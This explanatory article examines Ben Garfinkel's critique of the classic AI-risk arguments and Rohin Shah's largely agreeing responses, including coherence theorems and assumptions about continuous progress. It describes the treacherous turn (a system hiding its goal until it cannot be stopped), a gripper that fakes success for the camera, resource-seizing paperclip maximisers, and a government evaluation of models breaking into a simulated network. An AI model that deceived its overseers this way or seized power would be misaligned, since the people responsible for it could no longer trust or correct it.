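# Rohin Shah on Ben Garfinkel's critique of the classic arguments for AI risk

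## What Garfinkel argued, and who replied in the Alignment Newsletter

Ben Garfinkel researched artificial intelligence (AI) governance at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In a 2018 talk and a long interview released in 2020, he examined the best-known arguments that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He found these arguments weaker than their influence suggested. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research on making AI systems do what people intend, covered both the talk and the interview. Its editor, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later worked at DeepMind, largely agreed with Garfinkel in his comment on the interview.

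Garfinkel's audience was the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on future generations matter most. 80,000 Hours (2020), the careers organisation that produced the interview, acknowledged that it had promoted work on AI because of arguments like those he criticised. These arguments had led to millions of dollars in donations and many career changes.

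### The classic argument

The classic arguments are the case for AI risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made before deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, dominated the field. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is the main statement, and Yudkowsky's essays were the main source before it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, drew from this writing a "standard disaster scenario" with a few recurring elements. With the usual terms of art filled in, its premises are these:

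1. One AI system leaps far ahead. Within a short time it becomes more capable than any other system and any human. Such a jump, far above the earlier trend, is a discontinuity.
2. The system has a badly chosen goal. Its designers specify something simple that omits most of what they care about, and the system's intelligence does not repair the omission. Behind this lies the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.
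3. The goal leads the system to seek power. The premise assumes that the system is goal-directed: it chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them, across many situations. It also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources and survival.
4. Nobody can correct it. By the time the designers see what they have built, it is too capable for them to stop.

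In the standard example, a paperclip manufacturer gives a superintelligent machine the goal "maximize paperclip production". The machine works out that the best plan is to seize the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and its owner cannot stop it. The first premise provides most of the support for the fourth, because if several systems instead improved together over years, people would have a chance to see a milder version of the failure while they could still respond.

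### The 2018 talk

Garfinkel gave the talk in London at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Only part of the talk concerns the four premises. He began with a looser argument that he thought influenced many effective altruists: the future matters most, technology will transform it, and AI looks like one of the most transformative technologies, so working on AI must be a good way to shape the future.

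Garfinkel accepted all of the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. A longtermist needs leverage, which he explained as finding something that could go one way or the other and will then stay that way, for foreseeable good or ill, far into the future. A technology can matter enormously without offering such leverage. Electricity, steel, the wheel and the steam engine all transformed the world, but it is hard to say what someone present at the start of any of them could have done to improve its distant effects. Garfinkel asked his audience to picture an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for people today, and it is not clear that this man could have done much.

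How far the comparison applies to AI depends on how AI arrives. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued to Garfinkel in 2020 that if the first highly capable system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world, whoever shaped it will have a huge influence on the future. Garfinkel agreed in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, then explained why the adoption of farming, an extreme case, had been so hard to steer. Many separate communities competed and could do little to coerce one another or make binding promises. Once farming gave one group an advantage, the others had to adopt it or lose ground, even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred hunting and gathering. Norms and institutions also drifted over the centuries, especially before writing existed.

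Garfinkel says AI might escape both conditions. Sudden and centralised progress could leave one political community far stronger than the rest, which would end the competition that made farming close to inevitable. And if humans eventually step almost entirely out of the loop, the values of whichever group designed the systems might last much longer than human institutions have. So the leverage objection depends partly on the dispute over the classic argument. It has most force against someone who already doubts the first premise, because a person who expects one system to leap ahead can answer the example of the Englishman of 1780.

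The talk then turned to three concrete reasons for thinking that AI does offer leverage.

The first risk Garfinkel considered was instability. Countries will compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, which could make war between great powers more likely. Power might shift between states, new weapons might favour attack over defence or make accidental escalation more likely, and governments might misread one another during fast change. Garfinkel found these worries plausible but badly under-researched, so he was unsure how worried to be. He added, as a reservation he called somewhat callous, that a war of middling size by historical standards might not affect the very long run, so the instability would have to be severe to matter from a longtermist perspective.

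The lock-in argument is that some early decision about the design or governance of AI might become permanent, much as the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have had effects that outlived the people involved. Garfinkel replied that there are few historical examples of lasting lock-in, and even fewer in which people could have predicted what would be good to lock in. The major religions are the most prominent exception. He thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were probably not close, even if progress was quick, but acknowledged that others might disagree.

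The classic argument belongs to the third case, which concerns accidents. It is hard to build systems that behave as intended in all circumstances, and the failures could become more serious as the systems gain power and responsibility. At the extreme, a failure might derail civilisation. Garfinkel complained that little had been written about that extreme, that there was hardly any detailed written criticism, and that most of the writing predated the rise of deep learning. It relied on abstractions such as "optimization power" and on thought experiments whose weight as evidence is hard to judge, and many AI researchers who met the argument in summary found it implausible. He also raised more specific doubts about sudden jumps and about the idea that a machine is finished first and then given a goal, but he warned listeners that he was not a technical researcher.

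Some of these complaints don't identify a false premise. If the literature is thin and old, or experts are unimpressed by summaries of it, that is a reason to be less confident in its conclusion. Garfinkel called none of his concerns decisive, and he was criticizing only the published arguments. He said that many people in AI safety had given him somewhat different reasons for their work, and that he could not judge arguments nobody had yet written down.

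Garfinkel also did not conclude that people should leave the field. No cause is certain to influence the long-run future, he said, but AI safety and governance at least have plausible ways of doing so, which put them "head and shoulders above most areas". They were also neglected. He estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide worked on the technical or governance problems with very long-term effects in mind. About 5 per cent of the grants of the Open Philanthropy Project, the largest funder in the area, then went to risks from AI, and Garfinkel thought the right share should depend on arguments that people had mostly not yet worked out. He also worried that the movement might favour the subject for social reasons, because AI is fun to talk about, interest in it had become part of the community's culture, and outside sceptics rarely wrote careful replies.

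### The 2020 interview

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), published on 9 July 2020, is the longer version. Its first half-hour covers much of the same ground as the talk: the long-run implications of AI, political instability and lock-in. The alignment problem comes up after about 33 minutes, and a few minutes later Garfinkel starts to summarise Bostrom's argument, which he then criticises.

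In the talk, Garfinkel treated the accident scenario as one case among three and spent a few minutes on the objections to it. In the interview, he developed them at length. He argued that sudden jumps in capability are unlikely, that a system's abilities and goals tend to take shape together, and that the existence of many dangerous possible designs does not show that engineers will build one. He also discussed mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the training objective. He thought nobody had yet made the newer argument for risk based on it in enough detail.

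Garfinkel invited questions about the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he wrote that he had recorded it with Howie Lempel about a year earlier, so it reflects his views from roughly mid-2019. In the same post he said that he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, but still regarded AI safety and governance as high priorities. When asked for a number, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent. He said this was on the low side among people in the field, but more than enough to justify a lot of work.

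Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum LessWrong, objected to a slide implying that the community had only recently noticed problems with the classic arguments, and linked to his own earlier posts. Garfinkel replied that he had not meant to suggest this, and that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. He thought opinion had shifted mainly in the previous two or three years, partly because of a 2018 post by Paul Christiano that argued against expecting a sudden take-off. He saw no reason why someone could not have written that post in the mid-2000s.

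### Who wrote what in the newsletter

The Alignment Newsletter was Shah's project, but other people wrote for it. Its audio edition, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, is credited to "Rohin Shah et al." A note beside an item's title names a contributor who summarised it, and each opinion is labelled with its writer's first name. These labels are easy to lose when someone quotes a passage or cites an issue as Shah's.

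Issue #45, from February 2019, covered the talk. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, credited as "Richard", wrote both the summary and the only opinion on it. Ngo called the talk "eminently reasonable throughout" and said that it exposed a worrying lack of good public engagement with the basic ideas of AI safety, although several substantial pieces had appeared in the preceding months. His one quibble was with the word "accidents", which he thought misleading for a system that deliberately works against people. His summary is loose in places. He describes the Englishman of 1780 as a Victorian, and he treats lock-in as a question too little studied for any conclusion, though Garfinkel had offered a historical argument against lock-in.

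Shah added no opinion on Garfinkel's talk in issue #45, so praise for it quoted from that issue is Ngo's. The newsletter's format allowed Shah to comment on items Ngo summarised. He did so on the next item, about the card game Hanabi as a test for AI, where he added a separate opinion under his own name.

The interview is the harder case because two people gave opinions on it, and both agreed with much of what Garfinkel said. Issue #108, "Why we should scrutinize arguments for AI risk", went out under Shah's name in July 2020. A draft of its entry on the interview appeared in the forum thread that Garfinkel had opened. The draft has a summary, an opinion, and a second opinion headed "Rohin's opinion".

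In the first opinion, Asya Bergal broadly agrees with Garfinkel's criticisms of Bostrom and calls mesa-optimisation the best current case for AI risk. Bergal adds that AI belongs in the class of "new intelligent species" as well as that of new technologies, which is reason enough to take the danger seriously. A reader, rgb, thanked Bergal for the summary but questioned the claims about mesa-optimisation and new species. The reader contrasted Bergal's enthusiasm for mesa-optimisation with Shah's earlier remark that it was not yet clear whether such systems would arise in practice. The account "abergal" replied in the first person and corrected the species phrase to "new species more intelligent than us".

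In his own opinion, Shah recommends the full episode and writes, "Overall I agree pretty strongly with Ben." He suggests that some of the counterarguments come from a different frame than the classic arguments, because they generalise from current machine learning, while proponents of the classic arguments start from what any superintelligent system must be like. Shah is "not particularly sold" on that starting point either. His opinion does not mention mesa-optimisation.

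Other remarks by Shah fit this reading. In issue #80, he wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, seemed to regard its arguments as very strong, while Christiano found them plausible but not extremely strong evidence. Shah mostly sided with Christiano. In the forum thread, Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier longtermists had thought AI was by far the most urgent problem and all the criticisms were weak. Another participant said he remembered it differently, but Shah answered that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's.

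Shah strongly agreed with Garfinkel's critique. Bergal endorsed the argument from mesa-optimisation, which concerns inner alignment, the problem of making the goal a trained system actually pursues match the objective it was trained on. Shah did raise an argument about goal-directedness, but as the likely reply of people who defend the classic arguments, and he did not call it new or say that it convinced him. The view often credited to Shah, that Garfinkel defeated the classic arguments but left standing some newer ones about goal-directedness and inner alignment, merges the words of several people.

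## The objections Shah accepted: sudden jumps, separate goals and dangerous designs

Garfinkel raised three objections in the interview, each to a different premise of the classic argument. Shah had expressed similar doubts in August 2019, eleven months before the interview came out, and put rough probabilities on them.

### Sudden jumps

Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that much of the classic writing assumes a "brain in the box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI systems stay narrow for years and change little in the world. Then, within a day or a month, somebody has a single system about as clever as a person at nearly everything. The classic authors discuss at length whether such a system would become superintelligent. Garfinkel objected that he had found very little written argument for the earlier jump from narrow systems to this one.

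Garfinkel thought gradual progress was more likely, with AI systems taking on some new tasks each year and individual systems becoming somewhat more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already outperform people at most things, and many other powerful systems would exist alongside it. He also took seriously his colleague Eric Drexler's suggestion that specialised systems might do most of the work, so that very general ones never matter much.

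On either course, people would get warning. A flaw that would be fatal in a very powerful system should first appear in a weaker one, where it does limited damage and engineers can try fixes and discard those that fail. They can also use the intermediate systems to check the later ones. Garfinkel did not think warning was enough by itself. He said people saw climate change coming and have handled it badly, though he thought they were much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

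He put the chance of a very large jump below 10 per cent, a figure he called somewhat made up. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that progress eventually becomes radically faster than it is now, just as it is now radically faster than it was a few centuries ago. If that happens, he thought there was less than a 5 per cent chance that the shift would take two years or less.

People who expect a sudden jump often appeal to evolution. Chimpanzees make crude tools and humans have gone to the Moon, yet relatively few generations and mutations separate humans from ancestors no more accomplished than chimpanzees. If AI development followed a similar path, an extraordinary advance could come within a month after decades of unremarkable progress. Others expect a single decisive insight, or expect machines to match people once they have about as much computing power as a brain. Garfinkel knew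 of no public version of the evolutionary argument longer than a page, so he gave more weight to the history of technology, which mostly improves piecemeal. Some readers told him this was unfair to arguments that nobody had yet written up.

A forum reader named Elliot suggested that the first system clearly more intelligent in general than a human might not need a big jump to become dominant. A modest lead could be enough, even in a world full of powerful narrow systems. Garfinkel replied that smooth progress leaves no sharp line between narrow and general systems, and makes it harder to see how one group could get far ahead. He admitted that he did not know how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen. He also wrote that several powerful systems with bad goals would not protect people by keeping one another in check, any more than warring human communities protect gorillas. The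 main benefit of smooth progress is the chance to notice mistakes and learn from them, so the strength of the objection depends on how willing people are to use that chance.

### Goals and abilities that take shape together

Garfinkel accepted the orthogonality thesis and rejected the common retort that a really intelligent machine would know better than to make paperclips. But he disputed a "deadline picture" that often accompanies the thesis, in which AI researchers make machines steadily cleverer while safety researchers work separately on how to give them good goals. In this picture, disaster follows if the safety researchers finish late.

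In practice, he said, one process usually produces both a system's goals and its abilities. The rules that made the chess computer Deep Blue act as if it was trying to win also made it good at chess. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward score for its behaviour and adjusts to raise that score. It starts out acting at random and comes to act as though it has an aim only as it gets better at achieving one.

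His main example is a robot that learns, in simulation, to clean a house. If its designers reward it only for reducing dust, it will throw out dusty valuables and rip open the sofa cushions to reach the dust inside. The designers can add a rule about what to throw away, but no simple line of code captures the difference between rubbish and things worth keeping. They need a method that learns what people want, for instance from a person's ratings of the robot's behaviour or from watching a person clean. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are developing such methods, and until they succeed, nobody will have a house-cleaning robot worth selling.

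Garfinkel also wrote in the forum thread that the designers would notice the simulated robot's bad goal well before the robot learned to take over the world, and probably before it learned to operate a door knob.

Lempel asked whether the example works only because the robot does so little. Garfinkel answered that one could add shopping, email and even military planning without separating the goals from the abilities. He conceded more about tasks whose results are hard to judge. A city-planning system, an example he took from Christiano, might plan roughly as a human would but have flaws too subtle for anyone to spot. Garfinkel called this an "unhappy valley", where the training methods are good enough for people to use the system but not good enough to make it safe. He also accepted that someone who wanted to cause destruction might keep building a dust minimiser after seeing what it was.

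Shah later described a drawback of the same entanglement in an interview with Wiblin, when Shah headed AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do intellectually.) He said a model such as Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and a change meant to improve safety will have unforeseen effects on the others. If goals and abilities develop together, engineers may also struggle to correct one without affecting the other.

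A defender of the classic argument can give up the deadline picture and keep the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis concerns only what is possible and doesn't depend on whether engineers add the goal last. In *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, Søren Elverlin objected more broadly that several of the arguments Garfinkel criticises appear neither in *Superintelligence* nor in the 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about sudden take-off. Elverlin added that a spoken interview lacks the exact wording and references needed to criticise a text.

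The complaint has some force. Garfinkel himself called the brain in the box a background assumption, and he did not remember any argument for it in *Superintelligence*. He did have a source in mind for the separation of goals from abilities. Yudkowsky had often asked how to get a superintelligent system to move a strawberry to a plate without blowing up the world, as if the system would be built first and given its task afterwards. But if the classic authors never assumed that advanced AI would arrive suddenly, their readers need another reason to think that nobody would catch the problem earlier.

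Elverlin also pointed out that Garfinkel had not fully answered Lempel's question about whether narrow systems that are good at programming AI could quickly produce a general system. Garfinkel had replied that applied science consists of many different tasks, which machines would take over a few at a time. That is a reasonable answer about science as a whole, but AI research might need fewer of those tasks than building a chip factory does. Lempel later agreed that he should have pressed the point.

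### Many possible designs

Garfinkel objected to the inference that, because most goals would make a highly capable system dangerous, engineers will probably build a dangerous one. He didn't object to instrumental convergence itself.

Garfinkel pointed out that most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, since only one arrangement has every window closed, but that this is no reason to expect aeroplanes with open windows. Similarly, most possible preferences about how the matter in a room is arranged would involve tearing the furniture apart, but hardly anyone has such preferences. The proportion of bad designs would be a good guide to what gets built if engineers picked designs at random, but they test what they build and reject what works badly.

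He expected this to work with AI because of the other two objections: gradual progress gives engineers feedback, and a badly chosen goal usually spoils the product before it becomes powerful. He added that small changes to a neural network's parameters rarely transform its behaviour, so a system that does roughly what people want should not be a tiny change away from a murderous one. A change in the system's surroundings can alter its behaviour much more. When he spoke, systems that failed this way mostly looked incompetent, as when a program that has learned to complete English sentences is given a Spanish one. It would be more serious if a system stayed competent but pursued a different goal.

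Engineers can reject bad designs only if they can recognise them. The aeroplane comparison leaves out this difficulty, because anyone can see whether a window is open.

In the forum thread Garfinkel reduced the question to two things that must both happen for AI to kill everyone by accident:

1. Training methods that use apparently promising alignment techniques still produce a system that would do it.
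2. People do not notice that these methods have serious problems until they have made such a system.

He was sceptical of both. Since disaster requires both, good evidence against either would lower the risk. But they are not independent, because if the first is true, a system that can hide its goal makes the second much more likely.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn. A system with a goal its makers would reject behaves well while it is weak, because otherwise they would shut it down or change it. Once nobody can stop it, it pursues that goal. If systems can do this, good behaviour in testing is poor evidence of a good goal, and the early warnings Garfinkel relied on may never come.

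Garfinkel answered that clumsy deception should appear before skilful deception. He mentioned a simulated robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be handling the object. With millions of AI systems in use, people would catch some of them lying even if the systems got away with it 90 per cent of the time. He added that children lie a great deal although they often get caught. He also observed that the treacherous turn explains why a test might miss a destructive goal, but not how the system came to have one.

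The gripper is weak evidence for this, because finding a way to look successful is different from hiding a goal until it is safe to pursue. The more general point about clumsy deception is better, but it requires a period in which systems try to deceive people and often fail, and that period is shorter the faster their skill grows. Garfinkel accepted this and said that all his replies weaken as progress becomes more discontinuous.

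### Why Shah agreed

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* is an interview from 6 August 2019, when Shah was a doctoral student at Berkeley. One of the interviewers was Asya Bergal, whose opinion later appeared beside Shah's in the newsletter. Shah guessed that there was a roughly 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people in pursuit of its own goals. The estimate does not cover other existential risks from AI. Shah assumed that longtermists would make no further effort, but he still counted their past work and the presence of conscientious AI researchers. He had not yet adjusted the estimate for other researchers' opinions, and he said he worried that 90 per cent sounded far too confident.

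Much of this confidence depended on gradual progress. Shah imagined the most powerful AI going from below human level to far above it within a week, and put the chance of doom in that case at about 70 per cent, perhaps more. He trusted this number less than his others because he could hardly picture such a world. Since he put the total risk at about 10 per cent, his probability for such a jump could be at most about 14 per cent (0.1 ÷ 0.7). If it were 10 per cent, the top of Garfinkel's range, sudden jumps would account for 7 of the 10 percentage points of risk. These guesses are too rough for precise conclusions, but most of the risk could come from a scenario that Shah considered unlikely.

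In issue #80 of the newsletter, Shah wrote that most of his optimism came from two general considerations: there will be warning signs that machine learning researchers won't ignore, and the arguments for AI risk are not watertight. A comment of his on a list of eight heuristics that count against AI risk has the same character. He found six of them quite compelling even after learning the arguments:

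- People who predict technological doom have usually been wrong.
- Nobody has described a concrete threat.
- Nobody can test the claim empirically.
- The claim is too extreme.
- It has little basis in experience with existing AI systems.
- The danger is too distant for useful work now.

Garfinkel had some sympathy with people who reason this way, but noted that such considerations only determine how sceptical to be at the start and don't identify a mistake in the argument. The last two on Shah's list also become weaker as AI improves.

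Shah's biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was about sudden jumps, which he thought much less likely than they did. He also expected some of them to doubt that the machine learning community would really fix the problems it notices, and to think that developers would instead patch the visible symptom and release the system again. Shah pointed to fairness, where researchers did a great deal of work after discovering that AI systems treat groups of people unequally. Companies kept using the systems meanwhile, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example therefore supports only half of his case, because it shows that researchers took up the problem but doesn't show whether companies would hold back a valuable product. A reader of issue #80 argued that machine learning has a strong culture of trying random fixes until something seems to work.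 Shah said that historical studies of how people handled new technologies could change his mind.

Shah's reasoning about deception was close to Garfinkel's. He thought that if AI did cause extinction, it would almost certainly have deceived people first, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a less harmful attempt beforehand. Bergal asked whether engineers might see such an attempt and fail to recognise it. Shah thought they would investigate if a system deliberately hid information, but admitted that he had no particular argument that they couldn't misread what they saw.

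Shah was less worried than most researchers that competition would make developers reckless. He reasoned that going a little faster gains a developer slightly more power but also slightly raises the risk of a catastrophe that would kill the developer too. He said he would worry more if some developers did not believe in the risk, or if a small lead would give a developer a decisive advantage. Elliot's argument about modest leads would also weaken this reason for being less worried.

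Shah also shared Garfinkel's doubt about separate goals. He described systems trained by reinforcement learning as a "grab bag of heuristics" that correlate with high reward, and did not expect future systems to divide neatly into an objective and a model of the world. When an interviewer asked why that would make them safer, he said he didn't know that it would, but it mainly reduced his confidence in the existing arguments. He gave a rough 50 per cent chance of AGI within twenty years and a 30 to 40 per cent chance that it would come from essentially current techniques. If both happened, he thought the AGI was about 70 per cent likely to be something like a mesa-optimiser.

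### False premises or overextended ones

Sammy Martin, commenting on the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought Garfinkel had misdescribed the mistake he found. In Martin's view, each classic premise is a correct abstract argument that people applied too directly to the real world. For example, very capable AI will probably make progress much faster, but that acceleration need not happen overnight inside one machine. Martin also thought that orthogonality and instrumental convergence are true and necessary to any case for AI risk, but that they need further premises about how people develop AI. He compared the classic writing to the early stage of a science, when a vague picture precedes the details.

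Garfinkel largely agreed about orthogonality and instrumental convergence. He said he had never thought either thesis incorrect, only far from sufficient to show a high risk. He treated sudden jumps differently. Yudkowsky and Hanson had both assumed that growth would become much faster, and argued about how sudden, extreme and localised the change would be. Garfinkel wrote that if Yudkowsky was wrong about that, the classic argument contains a false premise as well as a gap.

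### Continuity in 2025 and 2026

Shah's later DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), explicitly relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps so long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. This allows Shah and his colleagues to test their safety methods on each generation of systems and to prepare only for the capabilities that might plausibly come next. They say they would very likely have missed some major problem if AI went in one step from a chatbot to a system that made all human work obsolete. A critic called the assumption "scary as all hell" in *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*.

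DeepMind's assumption that progress will be continuous is weaker than the one Garfinkel's objection needs. Shah and his co-authors place no limit on how fast AI improves in calendar time, and they think it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research and so produce even better systems. Developers might then have very little time to notice and respond to problems, and might have to hand some of the safety work to AI. Garfinkel was counting on people having time to learn from failures and build institutions, but progress could be continuous in DeepMind's sense and still be too fast for that.

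The evidence from 2026 broadly supports continuity in general capabilities. In October 2026, DeepMind reported that its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. That fits the 2025 definition, under which a bigger input may produce a bigger gain.

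Performance on a particular task can jump between models. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

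A steady trend can produce a change like this when a task has many steps that must all succeed. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a model has the same chance of completing each one, independently of the others. At 90 per cent reliability per step, the whole attack succeeds about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50). At 99 per cent it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent about 95 per cent. If each new model makes a tenth as many errors as the last, two generations of steady improvement take the attack from almost never working to almost always working.

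Shah had described a related effect in issue #80. He thought that a few underlying abilities, such as the ability to learn from culture, let humans learn many tasks quickly, and that most tasks require these abilities at a nearly human level. When AI reaches that level, it will seem to overtake people on many tasks at once, even if the abilities have grown smoothly. Some unevenness is also unavoidable because developers release separate models. A commenter on *Continuity assumptions* gave the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as an example, and suggested that people who argue about continuity really disagree about how large such steps will be.

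The network result is therefore compatible with steady progress in general capabilities, but it weakens the reassurance that Garfinkel and Shah drew from it. A model that fails a dangerous task every time may be only one or two generations from succeeding every time, and its failures alone aren't enough to tell whether it is. Easier tests can help with that. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, and at most eight months later the institute reported that the hardest one had been beaten.

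## The reply that superintelligence must be goal-directed

Shah's one substantive reservation in issue #108 was that Garfinkel reasoned from current machine learning (ML), whereas Shah usually imagined the classic arguments as "basically ignoring current ML" and starting from superintelligence itself:

1. Any superintelligent system is goal-directed.
2. Almost any goal gives such a system reason to seek resources and survival.
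3. So if anyone builds a superintelligent system, by whatever method, it will have reason to seek those things.

Suppose current methods never produce goal-directed systems. By the first premise, they will never produce superintelligence either, so anyone who builds it will have used a different method. The behaviour of today's systems is then weak evidence about how dangerous a superintelligent one would be.

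This reply is a good answer to anyone who expects future systems to be safe because present ones don't pursue goals. It also weakens the example of the house-cleaning robot, because the robot's goals and abilities develop together under a kind of training that may not lead to superintelligence. The aeroplane comparison still holds in a narrower form, since engineers could not choose a superintelligent design without goals but could still choose among goals. The reply doesn't answer the objection about sudden jumps, although a switch to an unfamiliar method would make earlier systems less useful as a warning. It also gives no reason to expect the goal to be bad.

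Shah could see the appeal of the first premise but remained unconvinced. He had argued against a popular argument for it in his 2018 post *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, part of a series on value learning (how an AI system might learn what people want).

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Shah later set out the popular argument in a comment on Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). According to this argument, a superintelligent agent follows the principles of rationality and therefore maximises expected utility, which leads it to seek resources and survival and kill everyone. Shah said he used to hear versions of this fairly often.

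Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent which breaks certain rules of choice will end up worse off by its own standards. For example, someone might prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and be willing to pay a cent for each swap to a fruit they prefer. Starting with an apple, this person pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for an apple, and ends up where they started with three cents less.

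The best-known theorem in this area comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles and meets four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle, as the fruit buyer's do.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
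- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one can then give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If A has utility 10, B has 0 and C has 5, a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of A, 20 per cent of B and 30 per cent of C has an expected utility of 6.5, so the agent prefers it to getting C for certain.

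Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to describe an agent's choices compactly. Ten outcomes make 45 pairs, but if the agent's preferences are never circular, a single ranking of the ten outcomes covers every pair. Ten numbers are still enough to cover the infinitely many gambles over those outcomes. But the numbers can be anything, so we can't use the theorem to predict which outcomes an agent will favour. In a world without chance, the conditions about gambles don't apply, and the theorem requires little more than that preferences not be circular. Shah asked whether anyone really thought they could argue from that to human extinction.

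### The twitching robot

Suppose a robot's motors follow a fixed list of random numbers, which makes it twitch left or right at each moment. Ten moments allow 2^10 = 1,024 possible histories. A utility function can assign 1 to the exact history that the robot produces and 0 to the other 1,023. The robot maximises expected utility under this function, since even one different twitch would have scored 0, but it pursues nothing that we would call a goal.

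Shah's own version also works when the world responds unpredictably. The robot gets 1 point each time it makes the move on its list, so ten listed moves score 10 whatever happens around it, and one departure from the list lowers the score to 9. The same construction works for any behaviour. The twitching robot therefore maximises expected utility just as the paperclip machine does, and we can't judge from that description alone which of them is dangerous.

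A reader suggested that the robot might seize resources to make sure it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent system trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But this robot isn't trying to twitch. If it breaks down after the sixth move, the history that gets the 1 is the one where it breaks down at that point.

One objection is that the robot is not intelligent. Shah replied that in principle it could contain an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. He accepted that nobody would build such a robot, but the popular argument was supposed to work without relying on facts about what people would build.

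One possible repair is to assign utilities only to states of the world, such as how many paperclips exist, and not to whole histories. This rules out the trick with the robot, but it assumes that the system cares about states of the world, which is close to what the argument had to prove. Another critic argued that if developers reward a system for results, training will remove habits such as trading in circles. That is a good reason to expect goals, but it depends on how people train AI and does not follow from rationality alone.

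Reactions to the essay mostly conceded its narrow point. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning "technically sound" but finds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) judges Shah "broadly correct" but considers the issue more complex than he allowed. Shah did not always side against Yudkowsky on coherence arguments. After Garfinkel criticised Yudkowsky's use of them in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, comments by Shah and another reader alerted him to a more favourable interpretation, so he wrote that he would add caveats or drop the passage.

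### From weak goals to strong ones

Grace argued that there is still pressure toward coherence. A system with weak and conflicting drives gets less of what it is after than it could, so it has reason to become more consistent, and people fear systems that consistently pursue outcomes. Shah agreed that this makes sense for a system that already has weak goals, though neither of them knew how strong the pressure would be. He doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having even weak goals. He could imagine superintelligent expert systems that care about nothing, and he found it questionable whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything.

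Ngo illustrated a deeper worry with the "health points" of computer games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about why more points are better. Real people also die if they take enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. Ngo thought expected utility had a similar relation to the goals of real agents. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a rigorous theory of health points would still greatly help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but he still objected to using utilities to reason about how to design AI.

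A later philosophical essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes a claim that Shah had not challenged, that an agent which does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a course that is worse by its own standards. Its main target is completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose you can't rank a job as a musician against a job as a lawyer, and a small raise for the musician wouldn't change that. You might then swap the better-paid music job for the law job, and the law job for the worse-paid music job, which you like less than the job you started with. But you can avoid this without ranking the careers, by never choosing an option that you like less than one you have already turned down.

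Critics of the essay replied that completeness is a reasonable condition. They also argued that a rule like this is an awkward addition that might fail in unusual cases, whereas consistent preferences would be simpler. They may be right about what training tends to produce. That is again a claim about how AI develops, and Shah's objection does not rule out such claims.

### Why people may build agents anyway

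Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* is easy to misquote on this subject because by default it explains other people's views in terms they would accept, with Shah's own additions in italics. It summarizes the field as holding that AI systems are not mathematically required to have utility functions, except in an empty sense, but that there are "intuitive and conceptual reasons" to expect people to build goal-directed agents. It adds that other approaches are worth exploring. The review's short version, which does not try to represent each side accurately, calls the intuitions and conceptual arguments "still quite strong".

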